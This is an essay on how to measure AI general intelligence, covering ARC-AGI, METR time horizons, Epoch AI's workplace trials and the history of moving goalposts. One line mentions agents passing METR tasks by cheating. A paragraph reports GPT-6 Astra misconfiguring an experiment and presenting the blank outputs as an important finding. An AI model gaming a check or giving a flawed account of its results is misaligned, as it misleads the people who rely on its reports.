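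*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the competition from an open model, compressed to run offline on a single graphics card. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for version 3, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices working together. This is a considerable engineering achievement, but the score partly measures the ingenuity of the people who prepared the system for this test.

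### Adding up ten abilities

ARC-AGI tests one kind of ability in depth, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to cover the whole range. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it takes a list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum score of 100.

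| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had more than twice GPT-4's total but still got nothing for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't go on learning from experience as a new employee does. Two imaginary systems show how badly an average can mislead:

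| | Each of nine abilities | Long-term memory | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| System B | 9 | 9 | 90 | 9 |

System B could probably learn an office job, but System A would excel on the first day and have to start again on the second because it would remember nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare systems like A to a person with amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give System A zero and System B 9. Zero is too harsh a score if a customer's work never requires long-term memory, so no single way of averaging suits every purpose.

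Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth. Psychologists have evidence that people's abilities fall into ten groups, but this doesn't show that each group is a tenth of intelligence. A list based on human abilities may also fit machines poorly. In people the abilities tend to go together, so we can infer a good deal about the others from testing a few. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be astonishing in a person.

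The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a later system couldn't raise its total by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The total measures how complete a system is by human standards, and it can stay the same even when systems improve enormously.

Harnesses also make ability tests harder to interpret. A model with no long-term memory can compensate by rereading a long record of past conversations or searching stored notes. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. Someone judging the whole system might reply that the notes count as part of its memory, just as a person with a diary does remember appointments. One test is to give the system more experience than its notes can hold and check whether its work still improves.

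*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), keeps depth and breadth apart. Their grid has a column for narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and a column for general ones. The rows compare performance with that of people:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
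| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish | None |

The grid explains why Deep Blue could beat the world champion without anyone thinking it had general intelligence. It also lets two people agree that a system is general and disagree only about its level. But a general system needs to perform at a given level on only most tasks to be rated at that level, and Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include. A system at the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and useless at the other four might count as a general virtuoso, so this rule can hide complete failure on some tasks, just as averaging the scores can. Their requirement that a general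 system also be able to learn new skills gives some protection against this, if the tester checks for it.

### Checking a score before believing it

Leaked answers are the most obvious danger. Suppose a system can solve half the problems of some type without having seen them, but 40 of the 100 on the test were in its training data with their answers. It gets those 40 right and half of the other 60, so it scores 70%. A tester can detect this by writing new problems of the same difficulty. The score on those should fall to about 50%.

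Keeping the answers secret isn't always enough. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC's files use this numbering, but the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test. This shows that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the private puzzles. However, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results millions of times, which leaves little in the private puzzles that is new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions of the test, and it deliberately made the third version's private games unlike the public ones.

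One model in this year's competition had only 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's number, and was trained from scratch. Faisal reports that it scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which shows how far specialised training can take a small model. Few people would call this model generally intelligent, so such a score can't be good evidence of general intelligence by itself.

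A system can use shortcuts to get the right answers without having the ability being tested. In a trial competition before ARC-AGI-3's launch, the winner scored 12.58% with a small network that learned which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions until it reached a solution by chance or ran out of attempts. For the final games, ARC Prize aimed to reject any level that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Testers can check other tests for shortcuts by running a program known to lack the ability being tested. On a multiple-choice test, they can delete the questions and leave only the options. If a model still beats chance, the options contain clues to the answers.

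Unequal test conditions can favour either people or models. Human players of ARC-AGI-3 saw a coloured picture, while the models received the same grid as text. People had about 20 minutes for each game. The models had no time limit, but ARC Prize stopped them once they had used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level. ARC Prize also excluded the sessions of people who were barely trying. In another experiment, it let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, Astra built separate tools for navigation, combat and predicting patrols. The human testers did not even have a notepad, so ARC Prize attributes that result to the model and its tools together.

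The hardest mistake to avoid is inferring from a failure that a system lacks an ability. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, yet according to OpenAI it had finished the game Pokémon FireRed and beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended. It could evidently learn a game's rules when its memory was intact. Before concluding that a system lacks an ability, a tester should change the format, restore any memory that the harness deletes and allow more attempts. If the system still fails, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the ability.

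On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built, so an inability to read the grid didn't cause its original failure. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness, which is better evidence of a missing ability, though the model might still succeed with a different harness. The 97.1% score doesn't prove that the model could have found the strategy alone, because the researchers had developed their harness on a few of the public games.

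Successes need similar checks. A tester can change a problem's appearance while keeping its structure, or keep its appearance and change the rule, and see whether the system still succeeds. Marcus suspects that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and ARC-AGI-3's closed games can't show whether he is right.

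## Judging intelligence from work done

An employer could check Marcus's suspicion by giving the system real tasks. The practical standard is how its results compare with what competent people produce, and how much time people spend checking and repairing its work.

Suppose a task takes an employee four hours. If an AI system does it instead, she spends an hour checking the result and, when she finds a serious error, does the whole task herself. She misses one bad result in ten, and each one she misses takes up 40 hours of her company's time later.

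| AI's success rate | Checking | Redoing | Missed errors | Total hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A system that succeeds half the time would slow her down, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would save over a third of her time. These results depend heavily on the errors she misses. If she caught every error, even the 50% system would be worth using, at three hours a task.

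### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon turns success rates like these into a length of task. METR chose length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, as it explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The method, which METR sets out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

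1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for attempts that passed by cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
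4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon, and the time at which it crosses 80% is the 80% horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a post by the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These two points are enough to reconstruct the curve, which one can write as

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^k

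- p is the agent's chance of success.
- h is its 50% horizon, here 137 minutes.
- t is the time a person needs for the task.
- k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

At 80%, the left side is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The task length there is 25 minutes, so (137/25)^k must equal 4, which makes k about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5's chance of success at any length:

| Human time | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours 17 minutes | 8 hours |
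|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 66% | 50% | 26% |

The 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a headline that gives only the 50% figure can badly mislead an employer. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

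A system with a 50% chance of success across a set of tasks may do some of them reliably and fail others every time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks it always completed could therefore get reliable work from it despite its mediocre average.

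The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as one longer task, because a thousand people could each do one.

### Why strong models are getting harder to measure

At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the model that set that record, reached about 12 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, however, whose 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

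The interval was so wide because the tests contained few tasks that the model could not do. METR had added tasks in January but acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few even of the new ones (METR, 2026). Suppose the hardest tasks in a set are ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model that solves six of them has a 50% horizon of about 26 hours, and one that solves nine has a horizon of about 240 hours. Solving three more tasks therefore raises the estimate about ninefold. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

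On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week of forty hours is twelve times the ceiling of roughly 200 minutes implied by the simple S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's earlier data. The continued doubling is also evidence against the plateau they forecast for the summer.

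Longer tasks are expensive to time and often hard to grade. If three people each attempt fifty 40-hour tasks, METR has to pay for 6,000 hours of skilled work, about three working years for one person. Most of the human completion times in the new set are therefore estimates. Many long tasks also have no answer that a program can check, so people have to grade them, and METR has only a few tasks of this kind. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

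The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons were less stable. METR's average human times leave out people who failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too high, or all too low, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

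AI time horizons can double at a steady rate without progress being steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose with length for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

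### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI applied the practical standard to its own staff's jobs. Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, tested AI on his tasks in February 2026, and it failed all of them. In October, Epoch AI held a larger trial, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks from five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one try at each task and no human help.

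*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which graders scored AI models' work against a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each averaging 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

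One of the failures was a pilot experiment in which Astra had to test other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. A manager would have had to notice the mistake, explain it and have the experiment rerun. A manager who only skimmed the report might have published a false result.

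The trial leaves out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI had dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, its average score will understate how much of the work AI has taken over. A fair record over several years would keep the old tasks and count how many the models pass.

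In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch AI's standard for employees. A system can evidently lead on benchmarks and still produce work that one small research organisation would not accept. It is uncertain how many other workplaces this applies to, since their standards and mix of tasks may differ from Epoch AI's.

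### What OpenAI and Google found inside their companies

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026)). By mid-August the research department's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. That figure measures running time, so it includes time agents spend on useless experiments.

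In November, OpenAI published its agents' success rates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI said people were still central to AI development.

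The September definition of an intern that can do tasks that take several days is consistent with the November figure showing that agents fail most half-day tasks. The definition requires only that the system can do some long tasks with a person directing it, while the November figure is the share of tasks it completes alone.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compared such internal data with benchmark results. He estimated the horizon on real work at 80% success to be about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

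Naam's figures for real work come from OpenAI's November report and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The 46% completion rate on two-to-four-hour tasks gives a rough check on the OpenAI figure. If success fell with length as it did for GPT-5 in METR's tests, that rate would imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is somewhat longer than Naam's 16 minutes but still far below the benchmark estimate, and it is almost exactly what GPT-5 achieved on METR's tasks more than a year earlier.

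The benchmark side of the comparison is less direct, because Naam converts each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index into the horizon METR would probably have found. The ratios also depend on the choice of model. They rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google when he uses the best models available on 1 September instead of matching each company's model.

Some of the tasks that employees give an agent may be impossible, because a file is missing or the idea was wrong. If 15% are impossible, the agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this alone would make the 80% horizon look five and a half times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about a third shorter.

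The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and says that someone who knows the project would probably be faster. If a company's own staff would need a quarter of the time, an agent equally good at both sets of tasks would appear to have a horizon four times shorter at the company. Together with the impossible tasks, this would account for a factor of 22 out of Naam's 33. Both assumptions are only illustrative, but they show how much of the ratio could come from how people define and time the tasks.

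Naam also has hardly any data from Anthropic, whose models may do better. METR has seen some of the company's internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

These objections make the figure of 33 unreliable, but they don't remove the gap. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, and Epoch AI's trials also suggest a gap. METR had also found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

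### Why work is harder than tests

Goals at work are often unclear. METR's original tasks came with exact instructions and a program to score the result, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding good results. There is no such reward signal for choosing a research direction. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a year ago METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and that it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

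Work also depends on unwritten context. An experienced employee remembers why the team abandoned an idea last year and which customer dislikes surprises. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in two hours. The models Epoch AI tested had roughly a new employee's background, but a new employee can also ask a colleague what the boss wants and show a draft before finishing. A trial that allowed questions would show how much of the shortfall came from missing context.

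Employers need more reliability than a 50% horizon implies, because half the results would be wrong and someone would have to find out which half (see the opening table). How much they need depends on how much harm an error does. A program that suggests ten slogans is useful if one slogan is good, but a program that pays salaries has to be right nearly every time. The same reliability is also less useful if the failures are hard to see. An agent that stops and reports a missing file delays the work by a few minutes, but Astra's misread experiment could have wasted weeks of its employer's time.

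### What a failed job shows

An able person will also fail at a job if nobody gives them the password. To find out why a system failed, one can change a single condition and repeat the task:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Give it the files, accounts and tools that staff have | It succeeds |
| No memory of earlier work | Give it a full record of the project | It succeeds |
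| No trust | Have staff judge its work without knowing who did it | They accept work they would otherwise have refused |

If none of these changes helps, the system probably lacks an ability that the job requires.

In Epoch AI's trial, a lack of access or memory doesn't explain the most striking failures. Fable 5.1 had many examples of the organisation's charts in front of it when it produced one too cluttered to read. Astra had chosen the output limit itself and could see that the runs were blank, but it didn't recognise this as a failure. That mistake matters especially if Richardson and colleagues are right that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising. However, a single case can't show that Astra is generally unable to recognise failure, and human researchers also sometimes mistake a fault in their equipment for a discovery.

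Trust is harder to separate from ability in the companies' data. Decisions about what to work on and when to stop make up only a small part of what OpenAI's agents produce. This may be because the agents are bad at such decisions or because managers don't want to hand them over, and usage figures would look the same either way. Managers could find out by having agents and senior researchers rank the same proposals, then checking a year later whose choices turned out better.

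None of these trials measured learning on the job, which is what matters most under Chollet's definition of intelligence. An employer would gladly keep someone who met 65% of the requirements in the first week and all of them after three months. A system that stayed at 65% however much feedback it received would be far less intelligent by that definition. A trial with one attempt per task would still give the person and the system the same score.

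## When people change the standard after a machine succeeds

Epoch AI dropped chart-making from its October trial because a model could already do it, and it disclosed the reason. People who judge whether machines are intelligent often change their standards in the same way without saying so, and sometimes without noticing.

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after someone has met it, or in order to declare it met. In the AI effect, people raise the standard by no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. A company lowers the standard when it announces AGI by a looser definition than its own. Some changes in either direction are fair, since a test can turn out to be bad.

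### Where the sayings come from

Most people know the AI effect from a few one-line quotations, some of which are less certain than they look. In *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck describes a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts. She also describes an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed the programs that worked, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they had not yet solved.

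The best-known statement of this pattern is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, included it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and called it Tesler's Theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later wrote in his CV that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

Hofstadter's wording is about the name of a research field. It could be true without anyone being unfair, just as explorers stop calling a region unexplored once they have mapped it. Tesler's wording is about intelligence itself. Anyone who follows it as a rule will never call a machine intelligent, whatever it does, so they can learn nothing from testing one. Tesler was criticizing people who reason this way.

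John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", supposedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. The remark is second-hand, quoted by colleagues after his death in 2011. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (not the Fred Brooks of *No Silver Bullet*) made a similar remark that is easier to check. He told *Wired* in 2002 that every time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical" and people call it just a computation.

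### Three causes

These remarks point to three causes, which one can tell apart by when people change their minds.

| Cause | When opinion should change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the method | When someone explains it, even if the machine is rare | ELIZA's script |
| The tool becomes ordinary | After years of use, even if users never learn how it works | Speech recognition |
| People protect a special place for humans | On news of the success, even before anyone explains it | Reactions to AlphaGo |

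Learning how a machine works can be a good reason to think less of it, particularly for someone who cares about its inner process, but growing used to it is not. A speech transcription program does not get worse because every phone has one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that people stop calling a technology AI once it is useful and common enough. That explains why the label changes, but it doesn't justify a lower opinion of the ability.

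People have long wanted to protect a special place for humans. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) trace the belief that language and reason set humans apart back to Aristotle and the Bible. European schools taught it from the third century to the nineteenth through the Tree of Porphyry, a diagram for beginners in logic that classified humans as rational animals. Pothos and Widdows think this tradition helps explain why chatbots make people so uncomfortable, since chatbots are good at using language, which was supposed to be unique to humans.

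Tesler's explanation was similar. He thought many people define humanity partly by its intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

### The experiment with AI and trees

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about AI changes people's ideas of what it is to be human. Their 2023 paper reports five studies with 5,111 participants. The idea came from conversations about AlphaGo, in which Santoro noticed that people who discussed its victories soon turned to what AI still couldn't do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*).

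He and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic and language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

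In the main test, about 800 people read an article, half about an artificial intelligence revolution and half about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Further studies addressed other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, just mentioning advances in AI had the same effect.

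A small effect can still be reliable. With 400 people in each group, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. That shift would put the average reader of the AI article at only the 58th percentile of the people who read about trees.

The result is also weaker support for the AI effect than the name Santoro and Monin gave it suggests. The term usually means that people downgrade an ability once a machine has acquired it. Santoro and Monin expected this, but participants who read about AI rated logic and language just as essential to being human as other participants did. Those attributes fell only relative to love and humour. Participants were also rating what is essential to being human, which is different from what counts as intelligence. Someone can think that love matters more to being human than chess does and still call a chess program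 intelligent.

Santoro and Monin raise another limit of their studies in a summary for the psychologists' society SPSP. They ran the studies in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them. The later study by Cun and colleagues also can't show whether standards moved.

To test directly whether a machine's success changes people's standards, researchers could ask people how much intelligence a task requires, tell a randomly chosen half that a machine has just done it, and then ask everyone again. If they also explained the machine's method to some of the people they told, they could separate the effect of understanding the method from the effect of hearing that the machine succeeded.

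### Four questions for a changed standard

Kabbach asks whether researchers are changing their target, intelligence, as they try to model it. They probably are, and some of that is what one would hope for, since building a machine can teach people what a task really requires. Four questions help to separate a fair revision from a moved goalpost:

1. **Is the reason independent of the machine's success?** If pupils pass an exam by memorising old papers, the school should rewrite it. Their success revealed the fault, but the fault was there before. It helps if somebody pointed it out beforehand.
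2. **Would we apply the new standard to people?** If a person who failed it would still count as intelligent, it can't be a requirement for intelligence.
3. **Does it make new predictions?** Someone who says that the machine lacks a real ability should be able to name a task that it will therefore fail.
4. **Is the earlier success still on record?** A critic can say that a test was poor, but should also say that the machine passed it.

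Monin gives an example of an objection that fails the second question. He says that after each advance, people objected that the machine was only mimicking and matching patterns, though humans also learn by imitation and use plenty of shortcuts.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, describes a thought experiment by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1910 tries to come up with general relativity. This would be an excellent test of scientific genius, but only one person passed it at the time, so a system that fails it may still be as intelligent as nearly everybody.

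The third question exposes a problem with standards that never change. Searle published his view of programs in 1980, long before language models existed, so people who share it aren't changing their standard in response to those models. But their view doesn't predict that a machine will fail at any particular task, so it doesn't help people decide which tasks to trust a machine with.

### Chess

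Shannon foresaw the argument about chess in 1950. He wrote that people generally believed that skilful play required thinking, and that a machine that played well would force us either to admit that machines could think or to narrow our idea of thinking.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess instead of crediting the machine with thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he had guessed that only a program with general intelligence would be able to beat every human player, and that such a program might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, days after Deep Blue first won a game against Kasparov, he told The New York Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He compared the machine's play to flying without flapping one's wings.

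Hofstadter had a reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence that didn't depend on any wish to exclude machines, though the timing looks suspicious. He had claimed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would be able to do much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the claim was false. If he had kept the standard, he would have had to credit Deep Blue with abilities it plainly lacked.

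The revision also does fairly well on the second question. Somebody who worked through Deep Blue's calculations by hand, as Turing did with his own much simpler program, would not earn a reputation for deep chess thinking. In a person, though, good chess is still some evidence of an ability to think well about other things, because people can't examine 200 million positions a second and have to choose their moves in another way.

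Hofstadter's new view also predicted that chess programs could become far stronger without learning to do anything else, and they have. The best program of 2020 was rated hundreds of points above any human player, and it still could only play chess. Finally, his words "I used to think" keep the old standard on record. A critic who said in 1997 that nobody had ever thought chess required intelligence would have failed the fourth question, since Hofstadter and many others had thought so.

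Hofstadter changed his mind at least once when later systems overcame his objection, instead of raising the standard. In 2022 he published nonsense questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they made sense, including one about the world record for walking across the English Channel. He took the answers as a sign of hollowness beneath the fluent language. This objection was specific enough for later systems to overcome. A year later, after seeing newer models, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

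### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test to replace Turing's, which he thought depended too much on deception. The test uses pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," and the reader must say what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, though the grammar stays the same. Levesque called the pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in 1972. A reader seems to need common sense about how objects fit into each other to choose correctly.

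The best program in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, got 58% of the questions right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, a language model trained on tens of thousands of similar questions had scored 90% on the standard set of 273, but hardly anyone concluded that machines now had common sense.

Researchers had good reasons for doubt, some of which predated the success. Levesque had required from the start that the questions be ones a program couldn't answer using statistics about which words occur together. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that about one question in seven broke this rule. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees, so a program could choose the roof from word statistics alone.

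Another reason is that scoring each sentence separately gives a program marks for always choosing the same noun. Suppose a program answers both sentences correctly in 80 pairs out of 100 and gives the same answer to both sentences in each of the other 20. It gets 160 sentences right in the first group and 20 in the second, for a score of 90%. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the score is 80%. This stricter rule removes the marks for repeating an answer and is just as easy to apply to people.

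The doubters also made a testable prediction. If the model relied on accidental clues, it should do worse on new questions without them. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues created a set of about 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande, and used a program to filter out those with obvious statistical clues. Their best model scored 79% and people scored 94%, so revising the standard was justified in 2019.

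In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, closing more than half of the remaining gap to human performance. Critics could still doubt that language models had common sense, but they needed a new prediction to justify that doubt.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues, is a good example of how to record a machine's success. Davis and his co-author Leora Morgenstern had helped Levesque develop the test, and Marcus was also a co-author. None of them had much reason to overrate language models. They accepted that machines had beaten the test and asked why beating it had required less common sense than they expected.

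### Declaring that AGI has arrived

For most of AI's history, people moved the boundary of intelligence to exclude machines. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser observes that the leading companies are now trying to remove that boundary. He adds that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

It is not clear what OpenAI claimed in September 2026. According to Axios, Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company itself said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, but Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI.

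OpenAI's charter, which METR dates to 2018, defines artificial general intelligence as AI systems that work largely by themselves and do better than people at most of the work people are paid for.

The evidence from real work falls well short of that. None of the models in Epoch AI's trials, including Astra and its successor, met the standard for one small organisation's employees. Two months after the announcement, OpenAI's own agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both results are for work done on a computer, where AI has the best chance, but the charter also covers work such as nursing, building and cooking. The day after the release, Bauschard also concluded that nobody had shown Astra to be better than people at most valuable work, and he called it "proto-AGI".

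Brockman did not argue that Astra met the charter's definition. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

One can defend "the AGI era" as a historical claim. Bauschard notes that the first smartphone lacked most features of today's phones, but the smartphone era began with it. He also recognises that such claims are hard to refute. If AI transforms the economy by 2035, Astra will look like the beginning, and if it doesn't, somebody can say the era is still young. The new standard therefore fails the third question. It also came from the company launching the product, which didn't explain what was wrong with the old standard.

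Brockman could have chosen an older standard that is easier to meet. Musser cites a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas, of Google, and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Some may find that definition too generous, but the essay gives a reason for calling the models general, and readers can check whether a system meets the definition.

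Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than us and reason much better, despite having read far less. No person could meet that standard, so it can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence, though it may be a sensible aim for engineers.

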